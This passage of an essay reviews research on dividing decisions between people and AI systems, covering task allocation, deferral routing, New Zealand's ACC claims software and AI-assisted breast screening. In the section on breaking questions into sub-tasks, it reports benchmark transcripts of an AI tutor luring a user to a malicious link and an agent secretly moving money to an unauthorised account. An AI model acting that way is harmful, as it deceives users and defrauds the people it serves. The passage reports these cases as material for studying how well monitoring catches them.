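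The experiment with reviews and birds has a related problem. Cabrera and colleagues told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on 73% of the items they saw. They did this to imitate an AI that people would want to use without making the session too long, and the mismatch was the same for everyone who had the AI. But a participant who saw no notes, believed the figure and reasoned perfectly would have trusted the AI too much, at least until she noticed its mistakes.

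The losses are real even if the criticism is right. People who are right 69% of the time with an AI that is right 73% of the time have done worse than the AI, regardless of what they were told, and an agency deciding whether to give people the final say has reason to care. But the criticism does weaken the conclusion that people are irrational, or that they couldn't do better with fuller information.

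It applies in part even to the careful experiment with radiologists. They received figures on the AI's performance, saw its output for 50 example X-rays, and had to answer questions about the instructions before starting. Some could also earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. But radiologists can't work out from an AI's overall accuracy how much its mistakes overlap with their own, and they needed to know this to avoid the more harmful of the two errors. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a wrong idea of how the AI behaves.

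## Can the parts of one decision be divided between person and system?

Zerilli and colleagues propose preventing bad overrides by leaving one part of the decision, d3, to the software and the rest of the case to the person, so that the person has nothing to overrule. Engineers have divided work along these lines since at least the 1950s, but very few experiments have tested dividing a decision this way.

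### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, which listed what people and the machines of the time each did better:

- People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment.
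- Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

Designers turned the list into a method by breaking a job into functions and assigning each one to the person or the machine, whichever was better at it. The argument from d0 to d3 applies the same method to a decision.

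Some entries are now out of date. The list assigned pattern perception to people, but software now matches faces better than many passport officers do. A designer can fix that by updating the list, but Nehemiah Jordan raised a deeper problem in *Allocation of Functions Between Man and Machines in Automated Systems* (1963). Once engineers can describe a function precisely enough to compare a person with a machine, they can usually build a machine to do it. Designers who rely on the comparison therefore tend to give machines everything that engineers can specify and leave people the rest, which was also Bainbridge's complaint. Fitts's report also warned against assuming that people could watch complex automatic machines and take over when the machines failed.

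### Three planned divisions of labour

Of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, only three gave people and AI separate sub-tasks in advance. Across the four comparisons in those experiments, people and AI together beat the better of the two working alone by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which includes both a considerable loss and a large gain. The other experiments averaged a loss of 0.24, but the difference between the two groups of experiments was not statistically significant.

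The same four comparisons give an average gain of only 0.16 over people alone. In any one experiment, a combination can't beat the better partner by more points than it beats the person, so the larger average gain over the better partner must come from how the review standardised and weighted the results. I have very little confidence in either average.

The experiments also divided different things. *A Human-AI Collaborative Approach for Clinical Decision Making on Rehabilitation Assessment* (Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues, 2021) is the closest to the d0–d3 argument. Therapists assess stroke patients by watching them do exercises, such as raising a wrist to the mouth as if drinking. Lee's software used a motion sensor to assess whether the movement was smooth and had a normal range, and whether the patient was compensating with other joints. It showed the therapist its prediction and the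 measurements behind it. The therapist then indicated which measurements mattered for that patient, and the software made a new assessment. This feedback raised the software's average F1 score, which penalises both missed problems and false alarms, from 0.84 to 0.91.

In this study, the therapist and the software supply different parts of one judgment, but the separation is incomplete because a therapist who has seen the prediction could choose measurements that push it towards the rating she already favours. The study also treated therapists' ratings as the right answers. It therefore shows that feedback made the software agree with therapists more often, but it can't show that the software became better than therapists at assessing patients.

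In a 2023 experiment by Hemmer, Westphal, Schemmer and colleagues, a model classified the images on which it predicted it would be more confident than the person, and the person classified the rest. The researchers allocated the work by case, so each image went entirely to the model or to the person.

Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization*, had 72 people with writing experience summarise either Reddit posts or British news articles. Some wrote from scratch, some edited a draft by a language model, and some edited a draft by a human. On the Reddit posts, the edited summaries were better than the drafts but worse than summaries written from scratch. On the news articles, the three groups did not differ significantly. An editor works on the same text as the machine and is responsible for the result, so the task is shared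 rather than divided.

| Experiment | System's part | Person's part | Person alone | System alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Assesses the movement | Chooses relevant measurements | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Hemmer and colleagues | Classifies some images | Classifies the others | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Lai and colleagues, Reddit posts | Drafts | Edits | 5.8 out of 7 | 4.7 out of 7 | 5.5 out of 7 |

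(The figures are those that Vaccaro and colleagues give. The first two rows show accuracy and the third shows rated quality.)

### Breaking questions into sub-tasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a more literal division. From several existing tests, they selected the questions on which GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, was least confident. For each question, the model wrote a list of sub-tasks, answered each one and stated its confidence. Participants answered any sub-task on which the model's confidence was below 80%. The model then combined all the answers into a final one. On average, it produced about nine sub-tasks per question and passed a fifth of them to people.

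Other participants answered the whole question after seeing the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. A further group worked without the model's help, though they could search the web. All three groups were lay people with experience of evaluating AI output. The table gives the share of questions for which most participants, or the model's final answer, were right:

| Kind of question | Questions | People alone | Model alone | People shown two answers | Sub-tasks divided |
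|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up | 20 | 45% | 30% | 30% | 55% |
| Comprehension of a long story | 16 | 38% | 63% | 56% | 63% |
| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| Puzzles and reasoning | 46 | 28% | 26% | 24% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 33% | 50% | 8% |
| Whether an AI assistant is behaving suspiciously | 17 | 53% | 82% | 76% | 0% |
| All | 122 | 35% | 38% | 39% | 30% |

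(The row on suspicious behaviour combines three sets of transcripts.)

Sub-tasks did not make people more accurate in Xu and colleagues' results, although they write in their introduction that both kinds of help did. This is true whether they count the majority answer, as here, or each participant's answer separately. Counted separately, accuracy was 26.3% with sub-tasks and 28.4% without.

The look-up questions are the best case for division. A typical one asked for a politician who took up a post in the same year as two other events, so each fact could be looked up separately. People answered nearly half of these sub-tasks. The divided method beat both people and the model working alone, but it got only two more questions right than people did. The model alone also seems to have relied on memory, while people could search the web, so a model with a search engine might not need people's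 help.

Division helped with the long stories for a different reason. The model did almost every sub-task, and the result was no better than the model's score alone.

The questions about suspicious behaviour show how division can go badly wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor discussed gardening while trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The model broke this into ten sub-tasks on topics such as weeds and ground cover, none of which involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model wrote 14 sub-tasks about spreadsheets and payments and answered them all itself. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so a score of 0 out of 17 suggests that the final step largely failed to address the question.

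Without those 17 questions, the results were practically the same: the divided method was right 34% of the time, people were right 32% of the time with or without the two answers, and the model was right 30% of the time. The experiment is therefore poor evidence against dividing decisions in general, but good evidence that the list of sub-decisions has to be right. At a border, designers can write one list and test it on thousands of travellers, whereas Xu's model wrote a new list for every question and nobody checked it before people started work.

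Some questions may also have no good list of sub-tasks. The science questions often required an answer that met several constraints at once, such as a molecule's symmetry and its measured spectrum. On some of these questions, the model answered every sub-task with at least 90% confidence, asked for no help, and still reached the wrong conclusion.

Xu and colleagues also looked at whether the model's answers misled people. The two suggested answers raised accuracy by 17 points on questions the model got right, but by only a non-significant 5 points on questions it got wrong. Sub-tasks made no significant difference to accuracy on either kind of question. The researchers attribute this to people not seeing the model's answers to the sub-tasks, but they also describe an interface that showed those answers, so we can't use the result to judge what hiding an answer would do.

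### The work that remains

Sidney Dekker and David Woods argue that moving a function from a person to a machine changes the rest of the job. Their paper *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), whose title plays on "men are better at, machines are better at", argues that automation creates new strengths and weaknesses in the people who work with it, often ones the designers did not foresee, rather than simply replacing a human weakness with a machine's strength. They think designers should focus less on who does what and more on how people and machines work together.

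In Lai's summary task, editors didn't have to produce the text, but they had to find out what was wrong with it and may have been drawn into keeping its structure. On the Reddit posts, people who edited human-written drafts also did worse than people who wrote from scratch, so the difficulty wasn't specific to AI drafts.

When software takes over one part of a decision, small changes in how well a person does the other parts can cancel the gain or add to it. Suppose an officer makes four sub-decisions, a case goes well only if all four are right, and errors in them are independent. She is right 90% of the time on each of d0, d1 and d2 and 80% of the time on d3, so she gets everything right in 58% of cases. Software that is right 95% of the time on d3 would raise this to 69%. But if no longer handling the passports lowers her accuracy on each of the other three to 85%, the figure falls back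 to 58%. If she instead uses the free time well and reaches 92% on each, it rises to 74%.

Dekker and Woods don't show which of these will happen, and the experiments on monitoring gave mixed results on whether people do their remaining tasks better after a machine takes one over. Still, Dekker and Woods's objection means that an agency has to measure d0, d1 and d2 before and after the change, as well as test the software on d3.

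### When a score changes what people value

A second objection applies even if the person stays just as skilled at the other parts. Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested it in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021). They had 2,140 lay people make simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial or granting government loans for home improvements. Some saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court or reoffend, or that the borrower would default.

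The estimates made people's predictions of risk more accurate, but they also changed how people used those predictions. In the bail task, participants became more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loans task, they became more cautious about risk in general, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. According to Green and Chen, these shifts counteracted the potential benefits of the better predictions.

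Risk-prediction software can change how much risk a judge accepts, even though that part of a bail decision is supposed to remain hers. This is a problem for complementary allocation because bail seems easy to divide, with software predicting what the defendant will do and the judge deciding how much risk justifies jail. Suppose a judge normally detains people whose risk she puts above 40%. With a score in front of her, she estimates risk more accurately but starts detaining people above 30%. A defendant whose risk is 35% now goes to jail, although nobody thinks he is more dangerous than before.

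Judges have more practice than Green and Chen's participants and may have firmer views about how much risk to accept. But a judge would have trouble noticing if those views shifted, because each decision would still look like a reasonable response to the score.

### Does the person need to see the output?

Zerilli and colleagues suggest hiding a superior system's outputs. This is a possible reply, because an officer can't give too much weight to a number she never sees.

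A person and a system can divide a decision when a fixed rule can combine their parts. For example, if a traveller must pass every check to enter, the gate can send its result, match or mismatch, directly to the system that opens the barrier. The officer can judge the luggage and the traveller's story without knowing that result, and the barrier opens only if the traveller passes all the checks.

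Dividing a decision is much harder when somebody has to trade one part off against another. A judge can't weigh a defendant's risk against the loss of his job without some idea of the risk. She could write down the highest risk she would accept for this defendant, given his job and family, and let software compare her limit with the score. That would protect her judgment about values from the effect Green and Chen found. But she would be choosing a number without knowing what it would mean for him, and many judges would probably refuse.

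Hiding the output can also deprive the officer of useful evidence. Suppose one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor, and the gate gives a borderline score that is 50 times as common among impostors as among genuine travellers. The chance that this traveller is an impostor is then nearly 5%, which is a good reason to ask more questions. An officer who doesn't know the score will conduct the usual short interview. The agency could send borderline cases to a desk for longer interviews, but the officers there would soon work out why people were sent to them.

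### What makes a sub-decision separable?

These cases suggest three conditions for handing over part of a decision. That part needs its own measurable outcome, little information should have to pass between it and the other parts, and the best answers to the other parts should depend little on it.

Nobody can establish that a system is better than a person without a measurable outcome. An agency can test a passport gate separately from officers' judgments about luggage, using photos of people whose identity it knows. A court can't test a risk score as easily, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Lee's therapists chose which measurements mattered, but the researchers could judge those choices only by whether the final assessment improved.

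The second condition concerns the interface between the parts. A passport gate takes a photo and a face and returns a yes or a no. An interface this narrow makes it possible to hide the output and leaves less room for misunderstanding. Xu's sub-tasks returned passages of text that a model had to interpret and combine, which amounted to another decision. For some logic puzzles, the model translated every statement into formal terms with complete confidence but never made solving the puzzle one of the sub-tasks.

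Herbert Simon described the third condition for systems in general in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside each part. At a border check, the match is nearly separable if an officer who wrote down her answers to d0, d1 and d2 before the gate reported would rarely want to change them after hearing the result. This seems right for luggage, since a forbidden plant is forbidden whoever carries it. It is less true of the traveller's story, which should sound less believable if the face doesn't match.

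An agency could test whether to hide the gate's result from officers by showing it to them for a random half of travellers and comparing their judgments of luggage and stories with those for the other half. If the judgments were much the same, hiding the result would make little difference. If officers judged more accurately with the result, they would be using real evidence and should continue to see it. If their judgments changed without becoming more accurate, hiding the result would do no harm and would keep it from influencing their judgment.

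## Can cases be divided between person and system?

An agency that can't separate the parts of a decision can still divide the cases. A passport gate could settle the clear matches and leave the doubtful ones to an officer. Both would make the same sub-decision, but for different travellers, so neither would check the other. The difficulty would then be deciding which travellers to send where before anyone knows the right answers.

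### New Zealand's accident claims

Zerilli and colleagues present New Zealand's accident-claims system as a model of complementary allocation. The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) pays for treatment and lost earnings after accidents, whoever was at fault, and handles about two million claims a year. Its staff used to assess every claim by hand, though around 90% clearly met the legal criteria, according to a technical summary by ACC (2018). In September 2018, ACC began using software to accept the clear claims.

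In Zerilli and colleagues' account, a claim goes through three checkpoints. The software checks that the form is complete, classifies the accident from the claimant's description (as a fall or a rugby injury, for example), and decides whether to accept the claim. A claim that fails at any checkpoint goes to staff. According to ACC's summary, however, the classification only supplies data for statistics and injury prevention and does not affect whether ACC accepts the claim.

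Two statistical models inform the final decision. The first uses 12 million past claims to estimate the probability that ACC would accept a new one. The diagnosis counts for more than everything else combined, but the model also considers the claimant's age, the delay in lodging the claim, and words in the description that often appear in declined claims. The software accepts any claim that scores above a threshold set by ACC. If a claim scores just below it, the second model estimates how complex the claim is, and the software accepts the simple ones because they cost too little to be worth a closer look. The rest go to staff, including claims with very rare diagnoses, which ACC deliberately scores low because it has too few past examples for a reliable estimate.

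The software can't decline a claim, which lowers the stakes of its errors but doesn't make it more accurate. A wrong acceptance costs ACC money, but ACC can reverse it if new information turns up, and no injured person loses treatment because of it. A person whose claim the software wrongly holds back still has to wait longer.

The system mainly divides cases, although Zerilli and colleagues use it to illustrate splitting a decision into parts. The software decides whether the law covers a sprained ankle, and staff decide whether it covers several severe injuries from a car crash. Zerilli and colleagues also write that staff could not handle the automated claims as accurately as the software does. But the software learned from ACC's past decisions, so when it is tested against them, the best it could do is agree with ACC every time. It is certainly faster than staff, but how its accuracy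 compares with theirs is unknown.

### What has happened to the system since

ACC reviewed the models in October 2019 and later released the review (ACC, 2022). The first threshold let the software accept 70% of ordinary claims, which exclude specialist claims such as hearing loss. The remaining claims put staff under considerable pressure, and the automatic decisions had been accurate, so ACC lowered the threshold. By early 2019 the software was accepting 90%. The division between software and staff therefore depended partly on how many claims the staff could handle. ACC approved 65% of claims within an hour, up from less than 20%.

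Each week, staff checked about 650 of the claims that the models had classed as acceptable. In 37,000 checks they found seven that ACC should have declined. At that rate, the 1.18 million claims automated in the first year would include about 220 mistakes. There may well have been more, because people are bad at monitoring a tool that is almost always right, and these staff found only one error every eight weeks.

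ACC (2025) confirmed that the model still only accepts claims or holds them for staff. ACC's undated *How we use algorithms to improve customer experience* reports that 92% of general claims are approved automatically.

Bradley (2026), in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider*, reported that ACC had been using a newer, separate tool since June 2026 to find people whose weekly payments it might be able to stop. The tool uses Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic, to search medical notes and transcripts of conversations with case managers. It covers people with minor injuries, such as sprains, who have received payments for at least 50 days. Staff review the claims it flags and decide what to do.

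In a trial, clinical advisers recommended suspending payments in 23.5% of cases with the tool, compared with about 15% when staff reviewed claims by hand. The tool may have been better at finding people who no longer qualified, but its flag may also have influenced the reviewers. Staff who referred a claim to an adviser had instructions to ask why the person's incapacity was *not* related to the injury, which is a leading question. ACC could test these explanations by mixing unflagged claims into the reviewers' queue without telling them which were which.

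In *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026), ACC replied that people still make every decision. It had changed nothing in half of the roughly 2,100 flagged claims, and its deputy chief executive could not say how many of the other half led to suspensions and how many to more support. The tool explains little of the recent rise in suspension letters, which reached 68,147 in the first ten months of 2026. Even if every changed claim had ended in a suspension, they would account for under 2% of those letters.

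Both tools leave decisions against claimants to people, but their mistakes affect claimants differently. If the cover software makes a mistake on its own, the claimant gets money they weren't entitled to. Someone wrongly flagged by the newer tool keeps their payments only if a reviewer disagrees with the flag.

### Learning to defer

ACC chose its thresholds partly by trial and error. Computer scientists have a more systematic way to divide cases, which they call learning to defer:

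1. Collect past cases with known answers, along with the answers that the system and the person each gave.
2. Use them to estimate how likely each party is to be wrong on a case with given features.
3. Send each new case to whichever party is less likely to be wrong.
4. If the person's time is expensive, send them a case only when the expected reduction in errors is worth the cost.

Suppose 80% of travellers have recent passport photos and 20% have old ones. The gate is wrong about 5% of the recent photos and 35% of the old ones, and an officer is wrong about 15% and 25%. The gate alone is right 89% of the time and the officer alone 83%. If the officer takes only the travellers with old photos, accuracy rises to 91%. In general:

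accuracy with divided cases = system's accuracy + share sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − system's accuracy on them)

Here the gain is 20% of 10 points, or 2 points. The officer is worse than the gate overall but still adds accuracy, and she doesn't need to be good at judging when to override it. She also can't overturn the gate's correct answers on recent photos, because she never sees those travellers.

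A simpler method, selective prediction, uses only the system's confidence and sends people the cases where that confidence is low. This can make decisions worse, because a case that is hard for the system may be even harder for a person. If officers were wrong about 40% of the old photos, sending those travellers to officers would reduce accuracy to 88%.

Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) ran an early medical test of deferral in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. Their system, CoDoC, uses the confidence score from an existing diagnostic AI, not the scan itself, and learns from past cases at which scores clinicians tend to do better than the AI. On a set of British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual procedure, in which two people read each image and a further reader settles disagreements.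 It did so without missing more cancers, and would have reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15%, but with only three of five commercial AI systems.

These results came from old records. Dvijotham and colleagues calculated what would have happened if clinicians had read only the deferred scans, but they had to assume that the clinicians would read those scans as well as they had when the scans were mixed with ordinary ones.

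### Sending uncertain cases to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested routing by confidence on a task that AI developers face. An AI and online workers judged whether 1,918 sentences by Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of usable answers that matched the most common one. When confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers used the workers' majority verdict instead of the AI's.

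| Sentences | Number | AI correct | People correct (majority verdict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more than 62% confident | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| AI 62% confident or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

(The first row is arithmetic from the other two.)

Dividing the sentences this way gave 89.3% accuracy, higher than either the AI or the people achieved alone. Both were less accurate on the low-confidence sentences, but the AI's accuracy fell much further. Routing depends on this kind of difference, and here the AI's confidence happened to indicate which sentences showed it.

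The gain of 1.6 points is fairly small, and a working system might do less well. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best for these same sentences, which makes the result look slightly better than it would with a threshold fixed in advance. A range of other thresholds also beat the AI, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on that choice. The human judgments also came from a small panel, with an average of 5.5 verdicts per sentence. Individual workers were right only 75.1% of the time overall. If single workers were worse than the panel by the same margin on the difficult sentences, using one worker per sentence would roughly halve the gain.

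### Who should choose the cases?

An organisation could instead let people keep the cases they feel able to handle and pass the rest to the system. One reason to do this is that people have information about themselves that a routing program lacks. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener and colleagues (2022) compared people passing cases to an AI with the AI passing cases to people. The task was image classification, and the AI was better at it than people on average.

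When the AI passed images to people, the two together did better than the AI alone, even if the people were not very good at the task. People did not benefit when they chose which images to pass to the AI, because they judged their own ability badly. They kept images they would get wrong and passed on images they would have got right. Their strategy of delegating what they found difficult was reasonable, and they weren't hostile to the AI.

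Letting the system route cases therefore looks like the better default, if someone has tested its confidence against real outcomes. But classifying images is a narrow task in which the person and the system see the same thing. A program can't defer a case because of something it can't detect, such as a silicone mask, so an officer would still need to be able to take over a case herself.

### Breast cancer screening

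The largest real-world tests of dividing cases come from breast cancer screening. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, and most mammograms are normal, so software that could identify the normal ones would save radiologists a lot of work.

In MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. Hernström and colleagues reported results for 105,934 women in 2025. The other programmes in the table were not randomised. In PRAIM, a German study that Eisemann and colleagues published in 2025, software labelled the mammograms it classified as normal and warned radiologists if they were about to clear one it rated highly suspicious. In Denmark, Lauritzen and colleagues (2024) compared screening before and after a region began using one reader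 instead of two for low-risk mammograms.

| Programme | Women | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without | Women recalled for more tests, with AI and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | 105,934 | 6.4 and 5.0 | 2.1% and 1.9% |
| PRAIM, Germany | 463,094 | 6.7 and 5.7 | 3.7% and 3.8% |
| Denmark | 118,997 | 8.2 and 7.0 | 2.5% and 3.1% |

MASAI's radiologists made 44% fewer readings, and those in Denmark made about a third fewer. All three programmes found more cancers with AI, though in Germany and Denmark the women screened with AI may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not fully correct for.

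Finding more cancers may not help women if the extra ones would never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening appointment. Gommers and colleagues reported in 2026 that MASAI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. This is good evidence that cutting readings by nearly half did little or no harm, but not that using AI prevented interval cancers.

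Some programmes use AI to replace a reader rather than sort cases. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI assess the same 55,581 women. Assessment by one radiologist and the AI led to 261 cancer diagnoses, compared with 250 for the two radiologists.

None of these four studies let software clear a woman without a radiologist looking at her mammogram. They show that a screening programme can use AI to decide how much human attention each case gets, but not that it can hand some cases over to AI completely. MASAI's radiologists also saw the risk scores and marks on suspicious areas, so they may have found the extra cancers because of this help rather than the sorting.

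PRAIM gives some idea of what full handover would have done. Of the mammograms that the software labelled normal, radiologists sent about 8,000 for further discussion, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. If the software had cleared all of these women, about 1,900 would have avoided a worrying and mostly unnecessary recall, and 20 would have left with an undetected cancer. Those 20 are a little over 1% of the roughly 1,750 cancers that radiologists found in the AI group. Better routing could change these numbers, but whether to accept the exchange would still be a question about values.

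### Should people see the system's answer on the cases they get?

When a system hands a difficult case to a person, it can also show its best guess. Agarwal and colleagues used their experiment with radiologists to work out whether it should. For each X-ray, they compared a decision by the AI alone, by a radiologist alone, and by a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. They counted $10 for the radiologist's time and, because nobody knows the cost of a missed diagnosis, tried a range of values for it. Their main results concern airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs.

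If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost everything. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Under the arrangement with the best diagnoses, mistakes cost less than when a radiologist reads every X-ray, and it saves $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

Showing a radiologist the AI's prediction is almost always a worse choice than at least one of the alternatives, the AI alone or the radiologist alone. When a confident prediction helps the radiologist, the AI alone is even more accurate and costs nothing extra. Unsure predictions can make the radiologist less accurate, so the radiologist should read those cases without them. If radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment perfectly, Agarwal and colleagues would assign them many more cases with the prediction attached.

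The analysis considered one condition at a time, which makes dividing cases look easier than it would be in a hospital. For the same patient, an AI may give a confident prediction that there is no airspace opacity but an uncertain one about an enlarged heart. A radiologist then has to open the X-ray anyway, and much of the saving is lost.

A later experiment supports dividing cases between person and system, but not hiding the AI's prediction from the person. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) asked people to check facts online. The best policy found was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest along with the AI's prediction. Showing the prediction barely improved accuracy, though, so most of the benefit came from the automation. People made less effort when they saw a confident prediction, but this matters less if those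 cases are automated.

On the sentences the AI was unsure about, Jain and colleagues showed workers the search results and quotations it had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. Overall accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when workers had no help. Showing the AI's verdict and confidence made workers rely on it too much. The evidence stopped helping as workers gained practice, so an organisation would have to keep testing what to show.

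Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiology experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol favour separating the roles of doctors and AI more generally. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes their three models. In the first, the AI starts, for example by gathering a patient's history, and a radiologist then interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist starts and the AI drafts the report. In the third, the radiologist and the AI take different cases, depending on how complex and clear the cases are, and handle some together. Rajpurkar and Topol expect hospitals to mix these models, perhaps using the AI-first model for chest X-rays overnight and letting doctors go first when teaching. This is a proposal rather than a test, and Rajpurkar co-founded a radiology AI company. But it usefully treats splitting the work within a case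 and dividing up the cases as methods that a hospital can combine.

### Mistakes the system is sure about

Routing cases by the system's confidence doesn't catch mistakes the system makes with high confidence. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI was wrong about 236 sentences. By my arithmetic, its confidence was above the threshold for about 125 of them, so more than half of its mistakes never reached a person. Even if the workers had been right about every sentence they received, total accuracy would have been only 93.5%.

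Sending people more cases catches more of these errors, but it also gives them more cases that the AI would have got right. On sentences where the AI was confident, workers were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 92% of the time. Reducing the AI's share would therefore have lowered accuracy well before it caught most of the errors.

Some confident mistakes occur because the system lacks relevant information. Most of the wrong acceptances that ACC's staff found were claims in which the accident, as described, could not have caused the injury. According to ACC's review, the models had no means of detecting this. If such a claim has an ordinary diagnosis and a prompt date, it still gets a high score. Retraining the same models on more claims would therefore be unlikely to help much. The review suggested adding a text-analysis tool that might catch such cases.

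ACC found the pattern only because people checked a random sample of the claims that the software accepted. At 650 claims a week, the sample is too small a part of the total to catch many individual errors, but it shows how often the software is wrong when its confidence is high, and whether that rate is changing. ACC's consultants recommended rebuilding the models if the checks found more than 30 wrong acceptances per 20,000 claims, and the highest figure by October 2019 was five. An organisation that has people check only the doubtful cases gets no such warning about errors in the rest.

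### A caseload of hard cases

When people share cases with a system, they see an unusual selection of them. Suppose 96 of every 100 claims deserve acceptance and the software correctly accepts 90 of them. Staff then receive the other ten claims, four of which they should decline. That is two in five, up from one in 25 when staff handled every claim.

An assessor who has good reason to reject 40% of her cases is less likely to approve them all out of habit than one who monitors a tool that is nearly always right.

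But the change also means that she should judge differently. The odds against a claim being invalid have dropped from 24:1 to 1.5:1, so much weaker evidence should now be enough to decline one. The signal detection studies found that people tend to adjust their standards too little, and an assessor who keeps her old standard will accept too many invalid claims. She could also adjust too much by counting the same evidence twice. For example, if the software held a claim because of an odd diagnosis, she might treat the diagnosis and the hold as separate reasons for doubt.

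Hard cases take longer as well. A hospital that automates the reading of half its X-rays can't assume it needs half as many radiologists, since the easy half probably took up less than half their time. Easy cases may also have given people a rest, or practice that kept up their skills.

All of this affects the estimates that the routing depends on. Step 2 of learning to defer uses people's accuracy on past cases, which they usually judged as part of a normal mix. Once the system removes the easy cases, people may become more careful, more suspicious or more tired, and the old estimates no longer describe them. Agarwal and colleagues mention this as a limitation of their own calculation, because a radiologist who knows that the AI handles the clear cases will expect every X-ray she receives to be difficult. An organisation can partly address the problem by measuring people's accuracy again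 after the division starts. It can also slip some clear cases into their queue to compare people with the system on cases that it would otherwise never send to both.

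## What helps people catch a flawed tool's errors?

Even after an organisation has divided up a decision as far as it can, people and imperfect tools still have to share some parts of it. Researchers have tested several ways to help people catch a tool's errors. Most of these remedies can also make people reject more of the tool's right answers, so a remedy, much like a human check, is worthwhile only if it leads people to correct more answers than they spoil. If a tool is right 90% of the time, for example, a remedy that leads people to correct 18 more of every 100 errors is worthwhile only if they spoil fewer than 2 more of every 100 right answers.

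### Accountability

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to look at the evidence before making it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this on students in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than students who did not have to answer for anything. Making students answer for their speed or their tracking did not reduce the bias. Having to answer for speed probably discourages checking, because checking takes time.

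*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result for 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

Accountability has worked less well with professionals. When Mosier and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable, it had no significant effect on their performance. In a later analysis of the data, the team found that pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But those pilots may have been more conscientious to begin with, and an airline can't make pilots feel accountable by announcing a new rule. An experimenter's demand may add little because pilots already answer to their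 employers and regulators.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the student experiments, in which accountability reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Accountability probably also slows decisions, since people who check more usually take longer. If people who feel responsible also want to contribute something of their own, as In-Mind suggests, accountability may lead them to overturn more of the tool's right answers.

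### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who have already formed an opinion can compare it with the tool's answer. Designers can encourage this by delaying the answer or by asking for a decision first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) call such designs cognitive forcing functions in *To Trust or to Think*.

They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove:

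| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct on meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | No suggestion | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly helped people resist wrong suggestions, though people with no AI did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people who saw its suggestion at once were right on about 72% of meals, and people with a forcing design were right on about 67%. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this 5-point loss cancelled most of the 19-point gain on the meals it got wrong.

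The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. It tested them only against designs that gave explanations, so it doesn't show how they would compare with suggestions without explanations.

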